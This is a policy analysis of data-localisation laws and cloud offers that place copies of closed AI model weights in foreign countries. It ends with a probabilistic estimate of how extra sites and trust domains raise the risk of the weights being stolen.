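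Gulf states have adapted the idea to attract foreign customers. A 2018 Bahraini law applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer keeps in Bahrain's data centres. Saudi Arabia went further in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use under its own law, or agree to let a company run one on similar terms. A Saudi provider could also host foreign customers' data under the law and courts of a designated foreign state.

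A data embassy satisfies a local-processing rule only if the customer's law treats the site as home territory, and a statute that simply forbids processing abroad would probably need amending. If the law does allow it, the weights have to be wherever the embassy is. A state could in principle put its embassy beside the developer's servers in Virginia and send its data there, without the weights having to move. An embassy in Riyadh would need a copy of the weights on site. One Saudi site might then replace a dozen national ones, but the copy would be in a country that is home to neither the developer nor the customer. Legal immunity would give the weights limited physical protection, since Saudi Arabia would control the land, the power supply and the cables.

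### Which rules force a copy

A rule forces a closed model's weights into a country only if it requires data to be processed there and leaves the customer no usable exception. Australia's ban on handling its national health records abroad is the clearest case among the laws described earlier. A rule that data must be processed within the EU requires a copy of the weights there, but not in any particular member state.

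Storage rules, and transfer rules with routes such as adequacy, make a local copy of the model convenient but not necessary. With a local copy, the customer's lawyers don't have to justify each transfer, and the vendor has a simple answer when a buyer asks where the data go. Developers that refuse to ship the weights may lose some cautious customers, but they can still lawfully serve the others from abroad.

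### Speed and capacity

Developers also have commercial reasons to run models near their users. Distance adds delay, though usually not much. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, and an ordinary request incurs that delay about once, because the reply then arrives in a continuous stream. A summary that takes five seconds to write would take 5.1. Lin and colleagues put the shortest delay people notice at about a tenth of a second, so distance matters for live speech. It also matters for software agents that make hundreds of requests one after another, because the delays add up. Even then, the model need not be in the user's own country, since a site in Singapore can serve Kuala Lumpur quickly.

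Capacity can be a stronger reason for a local copy. Chips and electricity are scarce, and a developer may put a copy wherever it can find both. A large customer may also pay for its own machines nearby to avoid competing with foreign users at busy times. However, Singh and Sengupta warn that on-premises systems and secure national clouds can be expensive. If no rule requires the copy, the developer can close the site when it finds cheaper capacity elsewhere.

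## Forms of in-country deployment that developers and cloud companies offer

A developer can run a closed model inside a host state in four main ways. They differ in where the weights are, who runs the machines, and whether a network link to the supplier remains.

- A foreign company's own region: the weights are in a data centre that the foreign company owns or rents in the country. Its staff run the machines, sometimes from abroad, and the site stays connected to the company's wider network.
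- A local partner's sovereign cloud: the weights are in a data centre that a domestic company runs with the foreign supplier's technology. A link usually remains for updates and support, but the partner controls who can log in.
- A national compute campus: the weights are in a large new data centre that a developer plans with a government or local investors. Another company often owns the site, while the developer or a cloud company runs the models over a permanent link.
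- A disconnected installation: the weights are on machines in the customer's building or another secure site. The customer or cleared local staff run them, and no link to the supplier remains.

In practice, offers mix these features, and some involve no closed model. Sovereign clouds that run only open-weight models and data-center campuses that have not been built add no copies of secret weights.

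### A foreign company's own region

A large cloud company already has data centres in many countries, so it can offer a model locally by loading the weights at one more site. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, relies on cloud companies for this. According to its *Data residency*, customers of Anthropic's own API can choose only between inference in the United States and inference wherever there is capacity, and Anthropic stores their data in the United States. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists more options through other companies' clouds. AWS's Bedrock service offers Claude with regional storage and inference in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. Google's Vertex covers the same areas except Canada. Microsoft's Foundry covers only the United States, with Europe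 "coming soon".

A "regional" deployment can cover more than one country. AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains that Bedrock can keep a request in one region, move it among regions within a geography, or send it anywhere in the world. A customer in Sydney can choose a geography that contains only Australian regions or one that covers the Asia-Pacific. If the operators of Australia's health record system chose the wider setting, they could break the law by sending a record out of the country, even though a copy of the model was available in Sydney.

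The company that owns the data center does not always run the model. Amazon operates Claude on Bedrock, while Google sells one version that it manages itself and another that Anthropic manages. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic operates inference on Microsoft's Foundry whichever hosting option the customer picks. All these companies are American, so who runs the model makes little difference to a government worried about the CLOUD Act. It matters more to Anthropic, because it affects whose employees work on the machines that hold the weights.

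Cloud companies also sell extra controls for customers who want more than in-country hosting. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time. Another Microsoft product, Data Guardian, restricts administrative access to people located in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* that by October 2026 Microsoft was also rolling out a system in which European partners oversee its engineers' access. These controls limit what Microsoft can see, but Microsoft still owns and operates the cloud.

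The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is physically and logically separate from AWS's global infrastructure, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Only EU residents operate it, and AWS intends to require EU citizenship. But AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so it gives weaker protection against American legal orders than a cloud run by an independent European company. Because the cloud is separate, any closed model that AWS offers there needs a copy of its weights in that cloud, in addition to any copy in AWS's ordinary Frankfurt region.

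### Local storage and local inference

Many products sold as "data residency" cover only storage. When a Korean company uses OpenAI's API with Korean data residency, OpenAI keeps saved prompts and answers in South Korea but may process each request abroad.

OpenAI introduced data storage in Europe in February 2025 and added nine more locations by October (*Introducing data residency in Europe*, OpenAI, 2025). In January 2026 it began offering local inference to eligible organisations using ChatGPT in the United States and Europe. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) later became the third location for local inference, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*.

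Microsoft has a separate plan for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. TechRadar's *Microsoft strengthens its in-country data processing push with more sovereignty options* lists 15 countries where the company promised to offer local processing by the end of 2026. The table compares these offers.

| Product | Local storage | Local inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API and ChatGPT for organisations | Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US | Europe, UAE, US |
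| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU (with separate commitments for France, Germany and Sweden), India, Japan, Norway, Qatar, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, UAE, UK, US | Promised by the end of 2025: Australia, India, Japan, UK. Promised during 2026: Canada, Germany, Italy, Malaysia, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, UAE, US |
| Claude through Anthropic's own API | US | US |
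| Claude through AWS | Asia-Pacific, Canada, Europe, US | Asia-Pacific, Canada, Europe, US |
| Claude through Google | Asia-Pacific, Europe, US | Asia-Pacific, Europe, US |
| Claude through Microsoft | US | US |

For OpenAI, "Europe" means the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. The company does not promise inference in any particular European country, so the table does not show that Germany or France has its own copy.

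Local inference may also come with an older model. OpenAI offers European customers GPT-6.1 Sol, while API customers who want their requests processed in the UAE can choose among GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page allowed only GPT-5.2 for the UAE. The delay could be due to caution about where the newest weights go, a shortage of local chips or slow approvals, but OpenAI does not give a reason in its documentation.

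Even with local inference, some work may happen abroad. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees only that computation on GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model, stays in the region. Ordinary processors elsewhere may still route requests or extract the text from an uploaded PDF. If a clerk in Abu Dhabi uploads a citizen's tax return, the model processes it in the UAE, but software in another country may extract its text first. A strict local-processing rule would probably forbid that, so a government could have a copy of the weights on its territory and still not comply with its own law.

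A buyer should also check the contract and the settings, as well as the list of regions. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, a personal blog post, reports that since April 2026 Microsoft has by default allowed inference for eligible European Copilot customers to run in the United States, Canada or Australia. Administrators who want EU-only processing have to switch the feature off. The post is weak evidence for a change of this size.

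OpenAI's models run in more places than its list shows. Copilot relies largely on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts in its own cloud. If Microsoft met its 2025 deadline for the United Kingdom, it was running a copy of an OpenAI model there while OpenAI's products offered only data storage in the country. A government that wants to know whether a model is on its territory therefore has to ask every cloud company that sells the model.

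Restricting inference to one region costs customers relatively little where the region already has the capacity. OpenAI charges 10 percent more for data residency on API models released since March 2026. Anthropic charges the same premium for inference confined to the United States, and neither surcharge covers building a new site.

### A local partner's sovereign cloud

Some governments want an American company's cloud technology but do not want the company to operate their cloud. S3NS and Bleu, the French-controlled ventures that use Google's and Microsoft's technology respectively, serve such customers in France. Meinhardt and colleagues describe such partnerships as a jurisdictional "shield" against American demands for data.

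For a closed model, the partner's staff would run the machines that contain the weights, so the developer must trust another company with its most valuable file. A licence to use Google's cloud software does not automatically include its Gemini models. The existence of S3NS or Bleu is evidence that a copy could run there, but does not show that one does.

OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany in September 2025 as a service for public employees. It would run in Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI. OpenAI would supply the model, Microsoft the cloud software and SAP the staff. The companies planned to launch it in 2026. Once OpenAI's weights are in Delos, a German operator will hold an American closed model. Strict sovereignty rules favour this arrangement, but developers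 have so far allowed it less readily than hosting in an American company's own cloud region.

Nvidia sells a related product through national telecoms companies. It supplies a standard design for an AI data centre, which it calls an AI factory, and the telecoms companies install these in their own facilities. Its partners include Ooredoo in Qatar and Telconet in Ecuador, and Deutsche Telekom launched an industrial AI cloud with Nvidia in late 2025. Nvidia promotes its own open-weight Nemotron models for such sites. An AI factory can run these without permission from any developer of closed models, so a country's presence on Nvidia's long list of partners is weak evidence that closed models are hosted there.

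### National compute campuses

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an international extension of Stargate, its programme for building data centres in the United States. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and raise money for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI planned to coordinate the partnerships with the US government and aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

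The offer does not include ownership of a model. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Malaysia that month, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). He meant that countries could choose how to use and adapt the technology, even if they could not afford a campus.

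By June 2026 OpenAI had passed its target, if every kind of agreement counts. But only about half of the 18 initiatives counted by Meinhardt and colleagues involved Stargate. Six concerned only education, and one, in Australia, involved an investment in computing outside Stargate. The number of initiatives is therefore a poor estimate of how many campuses there are, and an even worse estimate of how many campuses run models.

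The UAE was OpenAI's first partner country. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, with several American and Japanese companies, announced a one-gigawatt Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. OpenAI's product documentation is better evidence of a local copy than this announcement, because it lists models that customers can already use on GPUs in the UAE. It does not name the data centre, so the models could be running at the Stargate campus or elsewhere in the country.

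By July 2026 OpenAI had shelved its British project, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a sharp blow to Britain's ambitions. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI had promised that its models could run on hardware in Britain for public services, finance, research and national security. The British cloud company Nscale would host Nvidia chips at several sites, including one in north-east England. But OpenAI committed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 later. Other announcements that use the word "explore" may be just as tentative.

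Other Stargate projects are at different stages, and none is good evidence of a working copy:

- In Norway, OpenAI announced a campus near Narvik in July 2025 with Nscale and the industrial group Aker. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has since started to distance itself from the project.
- In South Korea, OpenAI agreed with Samsung and SK in October 2025 to explore building data centres.
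- In Argentina, the energy company Sur Energy leads a proposal for what could become the first Stargate site in Latin America. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) describes discussions with President Milei's government and the country's potential as a host, not a data centre in operation.

Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may be moving away from large campuses or trying to show financial discipline before it goes public. If it is moving away from large campuses, future copies are more likely to appear in existing cloud regions, which need far less money and construction.

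Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, announced a similar project in Saudi Arabia, agreeing in November 2025 with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to develop a data centre of more than 500 megawatts and make Grok available across the country. A data centre of that size could run many copies of Grok, but the agreement was for future construction and deployment.

### Partnerships without a local model

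A country can join OpenAI for Countries without hosting anything. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Chile's science ministry. The two sides will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and offer start-ups technical advice and mentoring. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and contains no commitment to invest or buy. The US government's American SI Exports Program, formerly the American AI Exports Program, supports the agreement, so even official American backing does not imply that model weights will leave the United States.

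A national partnership with an AI developer, even one with a large budget, does not imply that the developer's models run in the country. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to OpenAI for Singapore, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The programme centres on an applied AI laboratory and includes work on training and wider access. Yet OpenAI's documentation lists Singapore as a location for storing data but not for inference. Malta's agreement gives citizens free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, which they can use from any internet connection. Iceland provided language data in a partnership to help preserve Icelandic.

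These agreements may later lead to a local copy. Officials who have trained thousands of staff on ChatGPT may want to use it for confidential files, and then ask for local inference. Chile could ask for this after the joint team agrees on its first work plan, but the current agreement does not require OpenAI to accept.

### Disconnected installations

Google offers the clearest example of a closed frontier model running outside its developer's network. Google Distributed Cloud is hardware and software that customers can install in their own data centres. Its air-gapped version has no connection to Google or the public internet. In August 2025 Google made Gemini generally available on it and named several Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. A government that buys the system can keep its requests on site, and the model's weights must be there too. The customer or another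 trusted operator can run the machines, depending on the contract.

Local partners can also use their own staff to run disconnected systems, which are physically isolated. Meinhardt and colleagues mention systems in Malaysia operated by DNeX, a local technology company working with Google. Such a system does not necessarily include Gemini, because customers can use a disconnected cloud for ordinary databases and software.

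Microsoft's version has developed quickly, but there is less evidence that it supports closed models. Its Azure Local product runs parts of Microsoft's cloud on the customer's hardware. In a connected installation, software in a Microsoft cloud region manages the local machines. In a disconnected one, that software runs on site, so the system keeps working without contact with Microsoft (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). Microsoft made disconnected operation available worldwide in February 2026. It offered large AI models through a component called Foundry Local, at first only to qualified customers.

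Microsoft (2026) made Foundry Local generally available on Azure Local on 17 November 2026, for both connected and disconnected installations. Tools for building AI agents at disconnected sites remained in preview, as did a feature that lets a customer disconnect a connected installation without moving its data or reinstalling its systems. That feature matters to developers because a site that starts with a link to the supplier could later lose it. Microsoft also announced support for a more powerful Nvidia system for large models, but InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) notes that the company gave no date.

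Microsoft named no closed frontier model that customers can install in either its February or its November announcement. A smaller edition of Foundry Local, made for individual devices, offers the open-weight model families GPT OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi, according to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local*. The Azure Local catalogue may differ, and customers can bring their own models, but Microsoft's offer of offline AI does not imply that customers can get an offline copy of OpenAI's best model.

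AWS operates isolated regions for secret government work. In December 2025 it also announced AWS AI Factories, in which AWS installs and manages dedicated AI hardware inside the customer's data centre. Because a foreign company runs the machines, this arrangement is closer to a private AWS region than to a disconnected installation.

Smaller developers routinely offer local installation. Cohere, a Canadian company, installs its models in a customer's cloud account or on the customer's own hardware, including hardware with no outside connection. The French developer Mistral also supports installation on customers' machines. In October, Microsoft began offering Mistral Large 4 through Foundry and presented it as a way to build sovereign AI (Microsoft, 2026). Both developers have released weights for some of their models, although Cohere restricts commercial use of many of those it has released.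 They have less to keep secret than OpenAI or Anthropic, and each can sell ministries in its home country a model from a developer subject to that country's law.

### What the customer still depends on

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI studied the sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They concluded that the offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". For example, a partner-run cloud transfers daily operations to a domestic company, but that company still needs its American supplier's software. A country that builds its systems around Nvidia chips would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to AMD or Intel. Since the main alternatives to each American supplier are also American, changing supplier may not reduce a government's exposure to American policy.

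The Stanford group is especially critical of OpenAI for Countries. The group expects Stargate campuses to serve only OpenAI's own models, which would leave a host country with expensive infrastructure and no easy way to switch to another developer. This may be too pessimistic for campuses where another company owns the chips, because the owner could rent them to someone else if OpenAI left. The host country would then keep the computing capacity but lose the model.

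The study relies on public information about five large companies' main offers. It does not measure how customers' dependence changed after they bought these products, so "often" is a judgement about the products' design. The remaining dependence matters much less to a hospital that only wants its records kept in the country than to a defence ministry that fears being cut off.

The following table shows the status of the main offers in late 2026. "Copy" means a copy of a closed model's weights in the host state.

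| Form | Example | Status | Does it create a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's own region | Claude through AWS and Google in Europe and the Asia-Pacific | Running | Yes |
| Foreign company's own region | OpenAI inference in Europe and the UAE | Running, with older models in the UAE | Yes |
| Foreign company's own region | Microsoft 365 Copilot in-country processing | Promised for 15 countries by the end of 2026 | Yes, wherever it runs |
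| Foreign company's own region | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Open since January 2026 | Yes, for each closed model AWS installs there |
| Local partner's sovereign cloud | S3NS and Bleu in France | Selling cloud services | Only if they host a closed model |
| Local partner's sovereign cloud | OpenAI for Germany | Announced in September 2025 for launch in 2026 | Yes, once it runs |
| National compute campus | Stargate UAE | First phase planned for 2026 | Yes, once it runs OpenAI's models |
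| National compute campus | Stargate UK | Shelved | No |
| National compute campus | Stargate Argentina | Proposed | Not at this stage |
| National compute campus | xAI and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Announced in November 2025 | Yes, once it runs Grok |
| Disconnected installation | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Available since August 2025 | Yes, at each site that installs Gemini |
| Disconnected installation | Microsoft Foundry Local on Azure Local | Generally available since November 2026 | Not with open-weight models; Microsoft's announcements name no closed frontier model |
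| Disconnected installation | Cohere's private deployments | Available | Yes, if the model's weights are secret |
| No local deployment | OpenAI's storage-only regions, such as South Korea and the UK | Running | No |
| No local deployment | OpenAI for Chile | Non-binding agreement signed in November 2026 | No |

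## Counting the copies and estimating the added risk of theft

Hosting a closed model in another country may put one copy of model weights there or several dozen, depending on how many sites, models and backups the deal involves. The number of copies is a poor measure of the added risk of theft, because a thief needs only one, and twenty copies protected by the same security measures are not much easier to steal than one.

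### What counts as a copy

A stored copy is a complete set of weights on disk at one site. A site is one data centre, or one secured room in a building that several companies share. Backups count as stored copies because a thief can use them just as well. A loaded replica is a set of weights in the memory of one group of chips that answers requests. It vanishes when the chips lose power. A busy site may run hundreds of replicas from a single stored copy. A trust domain is all the sites under one operator, one set of staff and keys, and one legal authority.

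Suppose a cloud company runs a model in two buildings near Frankfurt with the same administrators. Each building stores one copy of the model on disk and has 50 groups of chips that each run it. Germany then has two sites, two stored copies, 100 loaded replicas and one trust domain. If a German company installs the model in a third building under its own staff, stored copies rise from two to three and trust domains from one to two.

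Two formulas give the totals:

stored copies = sites × (1 + backups per site) × models × live versions

loaded replicas = chips in service ÷ chips per replica

Live versions are the releases of a model that customers can still use. Developers usually keep an old release running while customers move to the new one, so both sets of weights stay on disk. The second formula applies to one model at a time, because a larger model needs more chips per replica.

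### A worked example

Suppose a developer agrees to host three models in ten countries, with two live versions of each. Every country gets two sites in case one fails, and no site keeps a backup:

10 countries × 2 sites × (1 + 0) × 3 models × 2 versions = 120 stored copies

If a domestic company runs both sites in each country, these copies sit in ten new trust domains. If one American cloud company runs all twenty sites, there are still ten new domains by the definition above, because each host state can give orders to the sites on its soil. However, these domains share much of their staff and software.

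The total depends heavily on the assumptions. One backup per site would raise it to 240, while one site per country with a single version of a single model would cut it to ten. The number of trust domains stays at ten in both cases, and fine-tuned copies for particular countries would add files but no trust domains.

The sizes of leading closed models are secret, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits, or half a byte, each. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), because it stores some of the numbers at higher precision. At that size, all 120 stored copies in the example would fit on eight 24-terabyte hard drives.

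The number of replicas is harder to estimate. In its launch post, Kimi (2026), Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips, so a site with 6,400 chips would run 100 replicas if each group of 64 held one. But AMD fitted the model onto eight of its own chips, and with groups of that size, 6,400 chips would run 800 replicas. AMD checked the model's answers on 1,319 school maths problems but made no claims about speed, so a commercial operator would probably use larger groups. In AMD's set-up, each chip held about an eighth of the model, so a thief who read one chip's memory would still need the contents of the other seven.

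### How many sites hold closed weights

No developer appears to have published the number of sites that hold its closed weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from lists of cloud regions that Claude's weights were in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, but gave no figure. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules.) Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same security standard in every cloud and declined to discuss specific partnerships.

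Lists of regions can overstate the number of copies, because cloud companies may route requests to another region. Microsoft's *Model availability for prompts by region* marks such cases with brackets. For GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, customers in France, Germany, Canada and Japan rely on a region elsewhere, while Australia, India and Singapore have the model locally. Counting every entry as a copy would be wrong for four of these seven countries.

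A minimum is easier to establish, since every promise of local processing implies at least one site in the territory. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists routes confined to the EU, Japan and Australia, so there are at least three sites outside the United States. Google's regional inference in Europe and the Asia-Pacific adds two more, bringing the minimum for Claude models to five. For OpenAI's models, the company's local inference in Europe and the UAE implies two sites. Microsoft adds at least one more with its Asia-Pacific zone, where it guarantees processing within the region but not in a particular country.

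The minimum for OpenAI would be much higher if Microsoft keeps its promise of in-country processing for Copilot, since 14 of the 15 countries Microsoft named are outside the United States. An upper figure comes from *gpt-4o*, a page on a personal website that tracks Microsoft's models. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 28 Azure regions, including American ones. Some of these regions may hold no weights, because a "global" deployment may run in any region that has the model, according to Microsoft's *Models sold directly by Azure region availability*.

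Between three and about 30 cloud regions outside the United States therefore probably hold OpenAI's closed weights, with at least 14 if the Copilot plan is on schedule. If 14 countries each had one site with three models, the number OpenAI offers in the UAE, they would hold 42 copies, not counting backups. The true number could be higher, since a cloud region often consists of several data centres. Disconnected installations of Google's Gemini are even harder to count, since customers have little reason to announce them.

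### The chance of at least one theft

A thief who takes one complete copy has the model and can duplicate it at will, so a second theft adds little. The quantity to estimate is therefore the chance that at least one site loses the weights. If the chance of theft at each site in a year is p₁, p₂ and so on, and the sites are independent, then

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

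If thefts at different sites are independent, multiplying together each site's chance of avoiding theft for a year gives the chance that all of them avoid it. Subtracting that product from one gives the chance of at least one theft. If each site has a 1 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.6 percent with ten sites and 18.2 percent with twenty. Over five years, it rises to 63 percent with twenty sites, although weights stolen in the first year would be badly out of date by the fifth.

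A single weak site can greatly increase the total risk of theft. If one of ten sites has a 5 percent chance of theft and the other nine have 1 percent each, the total is 13.2 percent. Bringing the weak site up to the standard of the rest cuts this to 9.6 percent. Halving the risk at all nine strong sites instead would cut it to about the same level, 9.2 percent, but would presumably cost far more. RAND makes the point without numbers, noting that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure extra copy, however good the security is elsewhere.

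The 1 percent is only an assumption. RAND asked experts to score 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for feasibility, but most of the scores describe one step of a theft from an average technology company, and nobody can convert them into a yearly chance for a guarded data centre. RAND also notes that the scores apply to a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the odds. In one of the few published guesses, Habryka gives a chance of about 6 percent that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights from its own data centres within a year. That guess covers attempts, whether or not they succeed, and an Anthropic employee who replied to the post thought such a plan unlikely. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

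### Shared software and staff

Real sites are not independent. Twenty data centres that run the same cloud software have the same flaws, and an attacker who finds one can use it at all of them. RAND explains that state agencies invest heavily in flaws in widely used software because, once they have paid to find one, each further use costs little. In 2017, for example, the WannaCry attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Staff create the same problem, because a spy agency that bribes one administrator with access to twenty sites can reach all twenty.

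It helps to split the risk at each site into two parts. Suppose that 0.8 percentage points come from failures that expose a whole trust domain, such as a corrupt administrator, a stolen master key or an order from the host government. The other 0.2 points come from failures at one building, such as a burglary. Each site still has a 1 percent chance of losing the weights, but the total for twenty sites now depends on how they are grouped:

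| Grouping of twenty sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One trust domain | 4.7% |
| Ten trust domains with two sites each | 11.3% |
| Twenty trust domains with one site each | 18.2% |

The split between 0.8 and 0.2 is invented, and a different split would change the totals but not their order. The worked example is the middle row. Adding a site in one of its existing domains would raise the total from 11.3 to 11.5 percent, while adding one in a new domain would raise it to 12.2 percent, an increase about five times as large.

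The table also oversimplifies by treating the domains as independent. They would probably all run the developer's own inference software, and a flaw in it could expose every site at once. If all the risk came from shared flaws like this, twenty sites would be no more dangerous than one, and the total would stay at 1 percent. However, this assumes that adding sites doesn't raise the risk at each one. Attackers would search harder for a flaw that opens twenty sites because it is worth more to them, and each new operator would have a chance to study the software.

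Shared systems can also let an intruder move from one site to another. This makes no difference if every site has the same weights, but developers may send older models abroad and keep the newest at home, as OpenAI has done with the UAE. An intruder who breaks into a foreign site that holds only an older model could then reach the newest one, unless the developer keeps the two networks separate.

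### New replicas and new trust domains

An extra replica adds almost nothing to the risk of theft because it runs in the same building as the others, under the same administrators, and anyone able to reach it could already have reached the others. More machines do increase the risk of physical tampering, since they need more repairs and more technicians, but the hundredth group of chips adds little to that risk.

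A new trust domain exposes the weights to people and authorities that previously could not reach them. The most important may be the host state. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may be legally able to compel a company on their territory to disclose data or change its operations, and that even close US allies have their own intelligence laws. RAND warns that securing weights will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations on their own soil. RAND's estimates assume a foreign agency that has to work secretly from outside, whereas a domestic agency can send inspectors or recruit the guards.

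A shared data centre may be a security weakness. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes data centres where American and Chinese companies lease space in the same building, and where a visitor could plant a spying device near the machines. A developer can avoid such sites more easily at home than in a small country with few data centres.

Physical access also removes some of the protection that a large file size provides. Sending a file as large as Kimi K3's over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, long enough for a watchful operator to notice. A technician who can copy the file to a portable drive doesn't need the connection. The weights on disk should be encrypted, so the drive is useful only to someone who also has the key, but a new trust domain may have its own keys and its own people managing them.

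Some new domains are more dangerous than others. Brookings expects the severity of the risks to depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what work the site does and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States. A second American cloud company in Canada is a new trust domain, and so is a state-owned company in a country that buys its weapons from a rival of the United States. The model can give them different values of p, but there is no good evidence on what those values should be.

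### Whether foreign sites add much

A developer with many domestic data centres could argue that it already bears most of the risk. If it has twenty independent sites at home, each with a 1 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 18.2 percent. Adding ten equally secure foreign sites raises that to 26 percent. More than two thirds of the risk in this example is domestic, so a government that asks for a local copy can reasonably say that refusing it would not make the model safe.

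The argument looks much weaker when the domestic sites form one trust domain. Their combined risk is then only 4.7 percent by the figures above, and adding ten foreign sites, each in a new domain, raises the total to 13.8 percent. The foreign sites therefore account for about two thirds of the risk. Most developers are probably somewhere between these cases, because the larger ones use several cloud companies at home, each with its own staff and keys.

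The number of people who can already reach the weights is disputed. Habryka estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people have access to systems that process Claude's weights if employees of the cloud companies are included, far more than the 50 to 100 that readers of Anthropic's policy had assumed. The Anthropic employee replied that there were more insiders of this kind at Anthropic than at other companies, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access. Habryka objected that a thief would not need authorisation, only a way to get at the machines. If Habryka is right, the domestic risk is already considerable and a few more foreign technicians matter less. But the same reasoning implies that every new operator abroad adds its own large group of people who could reach the weights.

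The formula also leaves out attackers' choice of targets. An intelligence service with a limited number of skilled hackers will look for the easiest of thirty sites rather than attack them all with equal effort, so the developer's risk depends mostly on its weakest location. Ten well-guarded foreign sites add almost nothing if the weakest location is the developer's own offices, where researchers work with the weights every day. But a ministry's server room abroad would determine the whole company's risk if it were easier to attack than those offices.

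The developer's argument is therefore quite strong for another region run by the same American cloud company in an allied country, but weak for the first installation under a new operator, particularly where the local intelligence service might want the model for itself.

### The case for few locations

RAND treats keeping all copies of a model on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems as basic security, because many other measures depend on it. For example, a company cannot monitor a copy it has lost track of. The measure is already part of the second of RAND's five security levels, which protects only against moderately skilled attackers.

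Protection against the most capable states would cost far more per site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities at the fifth level, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data flow only one way. A developer might afford a few, but hardly one for each of twenty sites in ten countries. With a fixed security budget, each additional site leaves less to spend on the others, so p may rise with the number of sites.

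Research on verifying international agreements offers a different argument, which is more about how a model is used than about its theft. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Any rule about how a deployed model may be used requires inspectors to know about and monitor every running copy, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They also note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial. In the worked example, inspectors would need access to sites in ten more countries, and a single undeclared backup could make their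 monitoring ineffective.

This argument depends on a future agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for one and say most of the methods they review need years of development. Still, a developer that spreads its weights widely now would make such an agreement harder to verify later, because the developer could not be sure of getting every copy back.

Keeping copies at too few sites is also risky. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings. A company that served the region from one building could lose its service there in an afternoon. Two or three well-separated sites would remove most of that danger, but each additional site would still increase the risk of theft.

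Better hardware could weaken the case for keeping weights in few locations. Experts consulted by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked two hardware technologies among the ten most important priorities in the field: confidential computing, which protects data and weights while chips are using them, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights. If these worked against an operator with unlimited physical access, a new trust domain would add much less risk. The module still has to be designed and built, so a developer deciding where to send its weights today cannot rely on it.

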